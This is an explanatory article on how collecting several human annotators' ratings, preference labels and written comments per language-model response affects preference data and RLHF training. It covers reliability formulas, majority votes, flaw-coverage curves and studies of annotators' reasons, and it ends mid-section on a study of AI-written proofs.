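# What several annotators' feedback on one model response adds to preference data and training

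## Why more than one person might judge the same response

Companies that build large language models train them partly on human judgements of the models' outputs. The people who make these judgements, for pay or for research, are called annotators. An annotator reads a prompt and one or two responses to it, then rates a response, picks the better of the two, or writes down what is good and bad. The company uses many thousands of these judgements to adjust the model. Annotators get tired, misread instructions, know some subjects better than others and have their own tastes, so the company has to decide whether one person's judgement of a response is enough.

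On a fixed budget, collecting more judgements per response means judging fewer responses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that he still updates, estimates that one piece of human preference data in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. A judgement by another AI model costs less than a cent. At a dollar each, $30,000 buys three human judgements on each of 10,000 responses, or one on each of 30,000.

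Developers still pay people for judgements, even though AI judgements are cheap. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes engaging workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Lambert reports that much of the industry regards human data as a major technical advantage. His rule of thumb is that human data has a lot of noise and little systematic bias, while the reverse is true of AI feedback. If he is right, collecting several judgements of the same response should help most when the judges are human, because averaging reduces noise but not bias.

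### From a judgement to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. At that point it tends to continue a question rather than answer it, so developers fine-tune it on example answers until it follows instructions. They usually then use human judgements to train it further, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

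*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, annotators rank different responses by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several annotators judged the same response, developers then combine their judgements, for instance by majority rule. Next, they train a reward model that can score any response, and finally they use those scores to fine-tune the language model. With only one annotator per response, the second step is unnecessary. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the language model on the rankings without a separate reward model, but developers still have to choose how many annotators to use.

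Annotators' feedback varies in how much information it carries. A rating is a number for one response. On Lambert's example scale of 1 to 5, 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, 3 means "acceptable, but nothing special", and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt the annotator thinks is better, and sometimes how strongly they prefer it. Some forms use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. In its early work, Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which forces a choice, and then reduced each answer to a winner and a loser before training the reward model. Developers can also make preference labels from ratings by pairing the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one.

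Written feedback is a free-text account of what is good and bad in a response. In *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with the textbook, Lambert describes it as a richer signal that is harder to collect and that developers seldom use extensively. An annotator can name a false date or a missing step in a comment, whereas a rating records only how serious the flaws seemed overall, and a preference label records only which of two responses was judged worse.

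Developers can use a reward model to train a language model or to select among its responses. In reinforcement learning, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-N selection, the language model generates N responses to one prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward, leaving the language model unchanged. In rejection sampling, developers then fine-tune the language model on the highest-reward responses. Lambert reports 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt for this method.

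Errors in the judgements carry through into training. Lambert describes the reward as at best a proxy for what people want, and warns that a model can over-optimise it. If annotators regularly overlook a flaw, the training data doesn't penalise responses that contain it, so optimisation doesn't discourage the model from producing it.

Developers can also use written feedback without a score. They can train a language model, called a feedback model, to comment on responses as annotators do, and then pass its comments to a second model that edits the response.

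### Preference probabilities and agreement

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If response A has a reward of 2 and response B has a reward of 1, the predicted probability that an annotator chooses A is about 73%. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same probability because only the difference matters. During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the annotator's actual choice. In this example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty across the dataset. If one annotator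 chooses A and another chooses B, the total penalty for that pair is smallest when the two rewards are equal.

The formula doesn't include annotators' reasons. An annotator who rejects B for a false date and another who rejects it for its rude tone supply the same data point. Lambert makes a broader version of this complaint in his lecture, that a single number has to compress helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's psychology and the interface on the screen.

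Researchers usually report agreement between annotators as kappa, which is the observed agreement rate minus the rate expected by chance, divided by one minus that chance rate. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Two annotators who agree on 70% of items when chance alone would produce 50% have a kappa of 0.4.

Whether a low kappa is a problem depends on the annotators' role. Coyne argues that agreement is a sensible check when annotators aim at a common standard, such as the designers' idea of a good response or whether a statement is true. It is the wrong check when annotators represent a population whose views differ, or when they have the authority to decide how the model should behave. Perfect agreement in a survey of public taste, for example, would be suspicious. Lambert lists whether to treat disagreement as noise or as signal among the field's open questions.

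A high kappa can also mislead, because annotators can give matching ratings after noticing quite different things. Kappa is computed only from the ratings, so it will be the same as if they had all noticed the same thing.

### The claim in HelpSteer3

Annotators can reach the same verdict for different reasons, which is the case Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA had in mind in *HelpSteer3*. Their paper presents a dataset of written feedback on model responses, together with edits that other annotators made based on that feedback. They based this process on how people improve their own work. An academic shows a draft to colleagues, or a programmer submits code for review, to learn which parts are weak and how to fix them. They argued that a low score for factual correctness is a poor substitute for written feedback because it may not show where the mistake is, especially in a response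 of thousands of words.

Wang and colleagues assigned three to five annotators to each response and kept the feedback of the three whose judgements of helpfulness agreed most. They wrote that three comments are preferable to one because "different people may identify distinct areas for improvement", even if their overall assessments are similar. Selecting for agreement ensured that the three judgements were close, so a second or third could add little to the first. Any substantial benefit from the extra annotators had to come from their comments.

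Wang and colleagues also claim that training a feedback model on several comments per response makes its samples more diverse. With only one comment per response, the model may over-fit, meaning that it learns to reproduce that particular comment. Diversity is useful in their system because it generates ten comments on a response and passes up to three of them to the editing model, and three near-copies would be hardly better than one comment.

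Wang and colleagues give both claims as reasons for their design. In their ablation studies, which remove or replace one part of the system at a time, they test whether dedicated feedback and editing models do better than a general model with suitable prompts, whether reinforcement learning improves the editing model, and whether editing needs feedback at all. None of these studies compares a feedback model trained on one comment per response with one trained on three.

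One of the two claims could also be true without the other. Three annotators who describe the same flaw in different words would make a feedback model's samples more varied without identifying any more flaws in the response. If they find different flaws but the system stores only their ratings, the additional findings are of little use.

### A steadier score and a longer list of flaws

A second annotator can therefore improve both reliability and coverage. Reliability improves because the overall score depends less on which person judged the response. Coverage is the share of the response's flaws that at least one annotator has noticed.

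Suppose a user asks a model to explain to a seven-year-old, in no more than two sentences, why the sky is blue. The model answers: "Air scatters blue light much more than red light, so blue reaches your eyes from every direction. The scattering is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the wavelength. Isaac Newton worked this out in 1871."

The response has at least three flaws. The credit belongs to Lord Rayleigh, not Newton, who died in 1727. The sentence about the fourth power is no use to a seven-year-old. The response also has three sentences, but the user allowed only two.

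The first annotator, who studied physics, catches the error about Newton, doesn't comment on the fourth power because it is correct, doesn't count the sentences, and gives 3 out of 5. The second, a primary school teacher, objects to the middle sentence and the length, doesn't think to check the history, and also gives 3 out of 5.

Suppose a company has two annotators judge the same response. Both rate it 3, but the first describes one flaw and the second describes two others. If the company keeps their comments, it has a record of all three flaws. If it keeps only the ratings, the second annotator has just confirmed the first one's score, and his fee might reasonably seem wasted.

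The reverse can also happen. Suppose both annotators notice only the error about Newton. One thinks it is a small slip and gives the response a 4, while the other thinks a false fact in a child's lesson is serious and gives it a 2. Their average is a better estimate of a typical annotator's rating than either rating alone, but together they have still found only one of the three flaws.

Agreement on a score can hide an error in it. An annotator who had noticed all three flaws might have given the response a 2. In that case both of the original 3s were too high, and adding more annotators who each miss something would keep the average near 3. Averaging cancels errors that differ between annotators, but it cannot remove an overestimate they share. To correct that, someone would have to combine the comments and rate the response again with the full list of flaws in view, and a pipeline built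 on separate ratings does not include this step.

The value of either gain depends on what the company is training. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns from the verdicts, so a flaw that only the second annotator noticed affects the model only if it changes which response wins. A feedback model learns from the text of the comments, so the second annotator's comment about that flaw becomes training data even if the verdict stays the same.

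A longer list of flaws is not necessarily better. An annotator can complain about something that is correct, and when Wang and colleagues inspected their early data, they found that annotators whose judgments differed greatly from the others' tended to be mistaken. Other complaints are matters of taste. An adult who asked the same question might have welcomed the fourth power, whereas the date of Newton's death is the same for every reader. Counting coverage makes most sense for factual flaws, because an annotator can miss a flaw that is really there. When annotators prefer opposite responses because they want different things, a second opinion adds more knowledge about people than about the response.

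Asking the first annotator to look again is also a cheaper alternative to adding a second. The physicist might have counted the sentences if the company had asked her to do this or had given her a checklist. Finding more in two people's comments than in one person's doesn't show that the second person is worth paying for. Researchers need to compare adding that person with a second look by the first, or with spending the money on a response that nobody has judged yet.

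The evidence on these points comes from statistical theory, comparisons of independently written reasons, controlled experiments, records of existing datasets, analyses of disagreement, training runs for reward and feedback models, and simulations and studies of cost.

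## Theory: what each extra annotator adds to a score and to a list of flaws

If a thousand people rated one response from 1 to 5, their ratings would scatter around an average. Say the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from that average, is one point. A single annotator's rating then misses the average by about a point. The mean of k annotators' ratings typically misses it by

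standard error = σ / √k

where σ is the standard deviation and each annotator's error is independent of the others'. The square root appears because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Two annotators reduce the typical miss from 1 point to 0.71, three to 0.58 and four to 0.5. Halving it once more takes sixteen.

### Majority votes

Preference labels are verdicts, so developers often combine them by majority vote. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows.

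Suppose each annotator picks the better of two responses 70% of the time. In a group of three, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. The majority is right 83.7% of the time with five annotators and 90.1% with nine.

A second annotator does not make the verdict more accurate. Two annotators who are each right 70% of the time are both right 49% of the time and split 42% of the time. A coin toss settles half of the splits correctly, which brings the total back to 70%. But the company learns which verdicts to trust, because when the two agree, they are right about 84% of the time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated the same probability for an 8–6 vote among fourteen advisers with the same individual accuracy. The probabilities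 match because under the theorem's assumptions only the margin matters, which is two votes in both cases.

These assumptions also imply a lot of disagreement. Two annotators who are each right 70% of the time agree on only 58% of pairs. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, their kappa is 0.16. Nine such annotators would still produce a good majority label, so a low kappa is not by itself a reason to discard the data. Sasahara and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which twenty advisers are each right 90% of the time. The majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent on about 61% of questions.

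When annotators differ in skill, the accuracy of their majority vote depends on more than their average accuracy. *More, better or different?* (2024), a paper on jury theorems, describes an extreme group of three whose members are right 100%, 100% and 10% of the time. Their average is 70%, but their majority is always right. In a more ordinary group, with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%, the majority is right 80% of the time, which is better than the group's 70% average but worse than its best member alone. A company that knows who its best annotator is can therefore lose accuracy by using the majority's answer instead of hers.

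### Reliability of an average

For ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the gain from extra annotators. Reliability here means the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between responses, as opposed to differences in who rated them. Call it R for a single rating. Averaging k ratings keeps the variation between responses and divides the annotators' part by k, so the reliability of the average is

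R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

*k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) applied this to a dataset in which 13 people rated how similar the two words in each of 353 pairs were. A single rating had a reliability of 0.59, and the average of all 13 had a reliability of 0.95. The formula gives 0.74 for two annotators and 0.81 for three, so the second annotator adds about twice as much reliability as the third.

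Wong and Paritosh also collected two new sets of 13 ratings for every pair. Single ratings from the two sets had a reliability of 0.574, while the 13-rating averages reached 0.940. When they gave the formula only two ratings per pair, its predictions stayed close to the measured reliability up to 13 ratings. A company could therefore have two annotators rate a sample of its responses and estimate how much a third or a fifth would add to the reliability of the average. The formula works only for averages, and they knew of no equivalent for majority votes.

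A reliability of 0.95 means that another panel recruited in the same way would produce nearly the same scores, though both panels could still make the same mistake.

### When annotators make the same mistakes

Annotators who follow the same ambiguous guideline, or who all trust a confident tone, tend to err together. If the correlation between any two annotators' errors is ρ, then k annotators reduce the noise in an average only as much as a smaller number of independent ones would:

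effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, three annotators are worth 2.1 independent ones and ten are worth 3.6. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, here 5, however many annotators the company hires.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items each already labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%. Cleverer ways of combining the votes hardly helped. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors had been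 independent.

Kohli's estimates are higher for people. Depending on the dataset, ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. At those correlations, three people's labels are worth 2.3 to 2.6 independent ones. This partly supports Lambert's view that human noise averages out better than AI bias, but the comparison favours people because the majority of the 100 human labels defined the right answer, so any mistake that most people made counted as correct.

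### How a list of flaws grows

For flaws, the sum runs differently. Suppose each annotator notices flaw j with probability p_j, independently of the others. All k annotators miss it with probability (1 − p_j)^k, so at least one of them notices it with probability

1 − (1 − p_j)^k

Suppose a response has three flaws, and an annotator notices the obvious one with probability 0.8, the moderately obvious one with 0.4 and the subtle one with 0.2. One annotator finds 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.4 flaws on average. Three annotators together find the same flaws with probabilities 0.992, 0.784 and 0.488, or about 2.26 flaws on average. The table compares this with the gains for scores, using the standard deviation of one point and the 70% accuracy from above.

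| Annotators | Typical miss of the mean rating | Majority verdict right | Flaws found, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 70.0% | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 70.0% | 1.96 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 78.4% | 2.26 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 83.7% | 2.59 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 90.1% | 2.86 |

The second annotator, who was no use to the majority verdict, adds more to the list of flaws than any later one.

The coverage curve comes from usability testing, where researchers watch people use a program, or ask specialists to inspect it, and list the problems. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted it to eleven studies. They replaced the separate probability for each problem with a single average, λ, so i people find N(1 − (1 − λ)^i) of N problems. The curve fitted most of the studies very well. The average λ was about 0.31, so five people would find 84% of the problems.

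λ varied a great deal, though. For an office suite it was only 0.12, so five people would find less than half of the problems. Three groups inspected the same telephone banking system, and λ was 0.21 for people without usability training, 0.38 for usability specialists and 0.58 for specialists who also knew that kind of system. At those rates, two people from the most expert group would find 82% of the problems and five from the least expert would find 69%, so choosing more expert annotators can help more than adding annotators.

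Using the same average probability for every flaw makes the last flaws look easier to find than they are. In the example with three flaws, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, which average about 0.47. If every flaw had that average probability, nine annotators would leave 0.01 flaws unfound on average. With the real probabilities they leave 0.14, about fourteen times as many, and nearly all of that is the subtle flaw. The first few annotators find the obvious flaw, and later ones mostly find it again. Similarly, in Nielsen and Landauer's office suite, 76 of the 145 problems that fifteen users ran into affected only one user.

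Flaws that take many annotators to find can still be serious, even though Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, found that specialists were more likely to notice a major problem than a minor one. Bastien (2010), in *Usability testing*, describes a study by Spool and Schroeder in which 49 people tried to buy something on shopping websites. The first five uncovered only 35% of the problems, and serious ones that stopped people from buying appeared only with the thirteenth and fifteenth participants.

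Independence can fail here too. If nobody on the panel can follow the algebra in a response, p_j for an algebra mistake is zero, and adding more annotators like them won't change that. Annotators with different strengths find more flaws together than the formula predicts for identical annotators. Suppose a response has two flaws, and each of two annotators finds 0.8 flaws on average when working alone. If both notice each flaw with probability 0.4, together they find 1.28 on average. If one notices only the first flaw and the other only the second, each with probability 0.8, they find 1.6.

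In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, Jung and Na (2026) had 32 AI judges each play a different user and talk to a chatbot. A panel of four found 3.3 times as many distinct issues as a single judge but gave nearly the same mean score. Eight judges gave a score 82% as reliable as that of all 32, but found only 42% as many issues. Each judge held its own conversation, so some of the extra issues may come from the chatbot behaving differently each time, which can't happen when annotators read the same response. Jung and Na also did not check that the issues were real. The controlled experiments bear more directly on how quickly the number of issues found grows when people judge the same item.

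### Estimating the flaws nobody found

The overlap between two annotators' lists is a clue to how much both of them missed. Biologists use the same idea to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. For flaws, if the first annotator lists n1, the second lists n2, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n1 · n2 / m

Suppose the first annotator lists six flaws in a long response and the second lists four, three of which are also on the first list. The second annotator found half of the first one's flaws. If she found half of all the flaws, her four imply a total of eight. Together they listed seven, so about one is missing.

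*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) derives this estimate for software inspections. The estimate allows one inspector to be better than the other, but it requires that all defects be equally easy to find and that the two inspectors work independently.

Some flaws are usually easier to find than others. Suppose 100 responses each have the three flaws from the earlier example, 300 in all. Each annotator finds about 140, and about 84 appear on both lists, so the formula estimates a total of 233. The annotators have found 196 between them, so the company would conclude that 37 remain when the true number is 104. The estimate is too low because both annotators find the obvious flaws, and the large overlap makes their search look more thorough than it was.

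Other failures push the estimate up. The physicist and the teacher who judged the answer about the blue sky listed no flaw in common, so the formula divides by zero. A correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman, (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, avoids this and gives five flaws. If the teacher's two flaws had included the error about Newton, it would have given two, so lists this short can't support an estimate. Mistaken complaints also inflate the estimate, since two annotators rarely make the same one. Different wording does too, if whoever compares the lists counts two descriptions of one flaw as two flaws.

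Estimates in software inspection have tended to be too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to assumptions that real inspections don't fully meet. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. El-Emam and Laitenberger are more hopeful about using two, because they tested something easier, whether the estimate leads to the right decision about inspecting a document again. If inspectors find 20 of 30 defects and the estimated total is 24, a company that requires them to find at least 57% would still correctly let the document pass. Chapman's version gave the best decisions in their simulations. For annotation, pooling the overlap across many responses could likewise help a company decide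 whether to pay for another round, even if the estimated number of flaws is too low.

### Two annotators who both give 3

The physicist and the teacher gave the same rating after noticing different flaws. Ratings given this way can be much too high. Suppose a response has two serious flaws, each worth two points off a perfect 5, and two annotators each notice a different one. Both give it a 3, but someone who noticed both flaws would give it a 1.

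If each annotator notices flaw j with probability p_j and deducts d_j points for it, the average rating approaches 5 − Σ p_j d_j as the number of annotators grows. The rating of someone who sees everything is 5 − Σ d_j. The gap between the two is

Σ (1 − p_j) d_j

and k does not appear in it. When annotators notice each of the two flaws half the time, a thousand of them still average 3. The standard error has become tiny, but around a number that is two points too high.

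Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, describe the same problem with forecasts. If several people each put the chance of an event at 90% based on different evidence, their combined evidence should justify a higher figure, but the average stays at 90%. They argue that averaging removes measurement error but doesn't pool what the forecasters know. They propose moving the average further from the figure one would give with no evidence. The equivalent for two 3s would be a lower rating, but 3 would be right if both annotators had noticed the same flaw. The company has to read their comments to find out whether they did.

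The gap does little harm if it is about the same for every response, because the ranking doesn't change. It does more harm when some responses have flaws that are harder to notice. For example, response A has one flaw worth two points, which 90% of annotators notice. Response B has two such flaws, and 30% of annotators notice each. The averages approach 3.2 for A and 3.8 for B, but annotators who noticed every flaw would give A a 3 and B a 1. Extra annotators then make the company more confident in the wrong ranking, and a reward model trained on that ranking learns to favor responses whose flaws are hard to notice.

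The sum is correct only if the deduction for each flaw doesn't depend on the other flaws. But an annotator who thinks one serious flaw has ruined a response may give it a 3 no matter how many others she sees.

It also assumes that both flaws are flaws for everyone. If one annotator deducts two points because the response is long and the other deducts two because it contains a joke, a rating of 1 fits a reader who dislikes both, who may be rare. A rating of 3 is a sensible estimate for a company that wants to predict how much typical users will like the response. It can also be a sensible estimate when the flaws are factual errors, since users overlook those too, but an error can still hurt a user who relies on the answer.

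Annotators who agree on a verdict may stop agreeing once they compare their reasons. Suppose two annotators both reject a long answer full of statistics. One likes long answers but believes the statistics are false, while the other believes they are correct but dislikes long answers. If the statistics are correct, the first annotator should change his mind. Economists call this spurious unanimity, which *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes as differences in taste and belief that cancel out to produce a superficial consensus. In this case, a list of both annotators' complaints would make the answer look worse than it is.

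A mistaken complaint has a similar effect. If the second annotator deducted two points for a statement that is true, the response has one real flaw and deserves its 3, but adding up the deductions would bring it down to 1. Mistaken complaints build up as the panel grows. Suppose each annotator makes one mistaken complaint for every five responses, and no two annotators make the same one. In the example with three flaws, the second annotator adds 0.56 real flaws and 0.2 mistaken ones to the list for each response. The fourth adds slightly fewer real flaws than mistaken ones, and the fifth adds 0.14 real flaws and 0.2 mistaken ones.

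## Comparing independent annotations: do people who agree on the verdict give the same reasons?

A second annotator adds more to a list of flaws when the two annotators notice different things. To measure how often their observations overlap, researchers can have several people judge an item separately and explain their verdicts, then compare the reasons of those who agreed. The most careful comparisons of this kind come from natural language inference (NLI), a task much simpler than judging a chatbot's response.

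### Same label, different reason

In natural language inference (NLI), an annotator reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Suppose the premise is "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" and the hypothesis is "A crowd is watching a musician". Two annotators choose neutral, one because the premise doesn't mention a crowd and the other because musicians also rehearse on stages. Their labels match, but the first relied on what the premise leaves out and the second on knowledge of what musicians do.

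In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted explanations like these into the eight categories of the LiTEx scheme. Six cover reasons from the text: what a word refers to (coreference), sentence structure (syntactic), word meaning (semantic), what a sentence implies (pragmatic), something the premise doesn't mention (absence of mention) and a clash between the two sentences (logical conflict). The other two cover reasons that need outside knowledge, which can be a fact about the world (factual knowledge) or a guess about what usually happens (inferential knowledge).

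Hong and colleagues applied the scheme to two datasets whose annotators had explained their own labels. In VariErr, the same four people judged 500 items and wrote one sentence to explain each label, 1,933 in all. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) lists them as three master's students and a postdoc. LiveNLI has 122 items, each annotated by at least ten crowdworkers. Hong and colleagues picked the four crowdworkers with the most items in common, which gave them 115 items to compare. One trained coder assigned each explanation to its most prominent category. A second coder did the same for 100 explanations from each dataset, and the two coders agreed with a kappa of 0.79 for VariErr and 0.83 for LiveNLI.

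Four annotators make six pairs, and category agreement is the share of those pairs whose two explanations belong to the same category. If three annotators cite absence of mention and the fourth cites inferential knowledge, three of the six pairs match and the item scores 0.5. If the annotators split two and two, two pairs match and the item scores 0.33. The table gives the averages, grouped by how the four labels split.

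| Split of the four labels | VariErr: share of items | VariErr: category agreement | LiveNLI: share of items | LiveNLI: category agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 44% | 0.76 | 22% | 0.62 |
| Three and one | 29% | 0.60 | 35% | 0.56 |
| Two and two | 23% | 0.56 | 23% | 0.60 |
| Two, one and one | 4% | 0.50 | 20% | 0.54 |

When all four labels matched, two annotators' explanations still fell into different categories 24% of the time in VariErr and 38% in LiveNLI.

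These figures include matches that would happen by chance. If two people picked categories at random, using each as often as one of VariErr's annotators did, about 30% of their explanations would still match. VariErr's figure may also be higher partly because three of its four annotators chose neutral more than half the time, and "the text doesn't say" is the natural reason for choosing neutral. In LiveNLI, all four labels matched on only 25 items, so the gap between 0.62 for those items and 0.54 for the most divided ones could easily be chance.

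Annotators who chose different labels also often gave similar reasons. When four annotators split two and two, only two of the six pairs share a label, so category agreement could be at most 0.33 if every pair with different labels also gave different categories of reason. It was 0.56 in VariErr and 0.60 in LiveNLI, so at least 34% and 40% of the pairs with different labels, respectively, gave the same category of reason. Many of these annotators seem to have noticed the same thing and drawn different conclusions from it, as when two people both spot a false date but disagree about how many points to take off.

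One item shows several of these patterns. The premise describes an author who began with hunches about what can go wrong in the management of agencies, and about what evidence would support or contradict them. The hypothesis is that the hunches were unrealistic. Two LiveNLI annotators objected that the text doesn't say so, yet one chose neutral and the other contradiction. The remaining two also chose contradiction, and Hong and colleagues put both explanations under inferential knowledge, though they make different arguments. One argued that a person who plans to write about a topic probably knows something about it, and the other argued that the author had given evidence for the hunches. The second argument looks like a misreading, because the author had only considered what would count as evidence.

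Hong and colleagues then calculated kappa in both directions. In both datasets, annotators who gave the same category of reason agreed on the label more than annotators who gave the same label agreed on the category. The categories partly explain this, since "absence of mention" nearly always goes with the neutral label. Still, a company could often guess the labels from the reasons, but would find it harder to guess the reasons from the labels.

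The wording of explanations varied far more than their category. When all four labels matched in VariErr, the overlap in two-word sequences between two explanations was only about 12%. Wording differences this large could by themselves produce the more diverse samples that HelpSteer3 predicts from several comments per response.

### Habits of individual annotators

If annotators choose more or less at random among possible reasons, asking the same person again would produce as many new reasons as asking someone else. Asking a second person is more useful than asking the first one again if people differ in what they habitually look for.

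Annotators seem to differ in the kinds of reasons they give. On the same LiveNLI items, one annotator relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%. In VariErr, one annotator used it in 30% and another in 12%.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested whether such habits are stable enough to identify a person. They trained classifiers to tell which of VariErr's four annotators had written an explanation, using 250 items for training and the other 250 for testing. A classifier that saw only features of style, such as length, negation and words like "might", was right 50.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

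A classifier that used a numerical representation of meaning was right just 41.9% of the time, because the representation mostly reflected the item's topic. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted the topic. If the vector **a** represents an annotator's label and explanation, the vector **q** represents the item, and both have length 1, they used

**a** − (**a** · **q**) **q**

rescaled to length 1. What remains is the part of the annotator's answer that doesn't point in the same direction as the item. This raised accuracy to 56.5%. When they averaged 50 of one annotator's explanations before classifying them, accuracy reached 96.4%. Averaging helps for the same reason as with ratings. The content of particular items cancels out, while the annotator's habits stay.

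They also shuffled the names on each item's four explanations 5,000 times. The differences in style between annotators were much larger with the real names than with the shuffled ones. The same pattern was stronger in a second dataset, in which four people judged whether two sentences were paraphrases.

One annotator's habits therefore affect everything that person judges, and a company that gives each response to a single annotator can't average those habits out within a response. But the classifiers could use the annotators' preferred labels and prose style as well as their reasoning, and someone who writes longer sentences doesn't necessarily notice more. The differences in LiTEx categories are better evidence that people reason differently, though they come from only eight annotators.

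Sarumi and colleagues trained models to predict each VariErr annotator's labels and to write explanations in that annotator's style. Adding the explanations raised the models' score for predicting labels from 70.5 to as much as 93.9 out of 100. But the training prompts contained the annotator's actual labels, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the explanations. The generated explanations were closest in meaning to the postdoc's and furthest from one of the students'. If some people's comments are easier to predict, a company would learn less from them.

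An annotator can also keep a label while changing the reason for it. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five people judge each of 225 hypotheses twice, first against a caption and later against the photograph it described. They then compared each person's two explanations for the 170 hypotheses where the pattern of disagreement had changed, 850 pairs in total. Both the label and the reason changed in 414 pairs, both stayed the same in 234, and the annotator kept the label but gave a new reason in 157. The reason was new in 40% of the pairs where the label stayed the same and the reasons were clear enough to compare.

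This compares the same people's judgments on different evidence and leaves out hypotheses for which the disagreement hadn't changed, so it doesn't estimate how often two annotators of one response would differ. It does show that a person can keep the same label while their reason for it changes. Riedler and colleagues also asked the annotators to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. With captions, average confidence was 5.4 when all five agreed and still 4.7 when they split three to two, so most of the disagreement was probably not guesswork.

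### Flaws in model outputs

An NLI explanation covers one decision about two sentences, but a model's response can have many flaws, and an annotator may mention any number of them.

An early attempt to sort such flaws came from the Allen Institute for AI. Gu, Tafjord and Clark (2023), in *Digital Socrates*, asked language models to answer multiple-choice questions about science and common sense and to explain their answers. Crowdworkers marked the kinds of significant flaw in each explanation and scored it from 0 to 5, before they saw a critique written by an AI model. They had eight kinds to choose from:

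- misunderstanding the question
- lack of justification
- incorrect information
- missing information
- incorrect reasoning
- incomplete reasoning
- an answer that doesn't match the explanation
- irrelevant material

At least two annotators agreed on a kind of flaw in 91.9% of cases. In 89% of cases, every annotator's score was within one point of the average.

Both measures are lenient, so these numbers don't show that a second annotator would be nearly redundant. Three annotators who give 2, 3 and 4 are all within one point of their average, although a 2 means "mostly incorrect" and a 4 means "mostly correct". Similarly, if two annotators mark incorrect information and a third marks a misunderstanding of the question, the case counts as overlap, even though the third has added something new. Category agreement as Hong and colleagues define it would be 0.33 for this case.

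Much of the overlap could also arise by chance. If three annotators each marked one of the eight kinds at random, at least two would match 34% of the time. If each marked two kinds at random, at least two would share a kind 89% of the time. Crowdworkers don't mark flaws at random, but if they often marked more than one kind, 91.9% would be weak evidence that they gave the same reasons.

Even if two annotators always agreed on the kind of flaw, they might not have found the same flaw. Suppose a long response contains four false statements and each annotator names one at random. Both always choose the category "incorrect information", but they name the same statement only one time in four. Broader categories group more distinct flaws together. For instance, merging LiTEx's eight categories into two, text and outside knowledge, could only raise agreement.

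Annotators can also put the same flaw in different categories. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, a question asks what best describes the heat and noise of a lawnmower. The correct answer is an increase in entropy, but the model chose mechanical advantage after explaining that the heat and noise come from turning fuel into mechanical energy. One annotator could call this incorrect information because the explanation gets the energy wrong. Another might have the same sentence in mind but call it incomplete reasoning because the explanation doesn't lead to mechanical advantage. To measure coverage properly, someone has to compare the complaints themselves and decide which ones refer to the same flaw.

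For some qualities, annotators reach different verdicts because they notice different things. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, had two people judge each of 62 pairs of mathematical proofs written by AI models. For 40 pairs, both judges were among the paper's authors, and for the other 22, one was an outsider with experience at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. A pair scored 100% if the judges' preferences matched, 50% if only one judge had a preference, and 0% if they preferred different proofs. Choosing at random would give about 50%.

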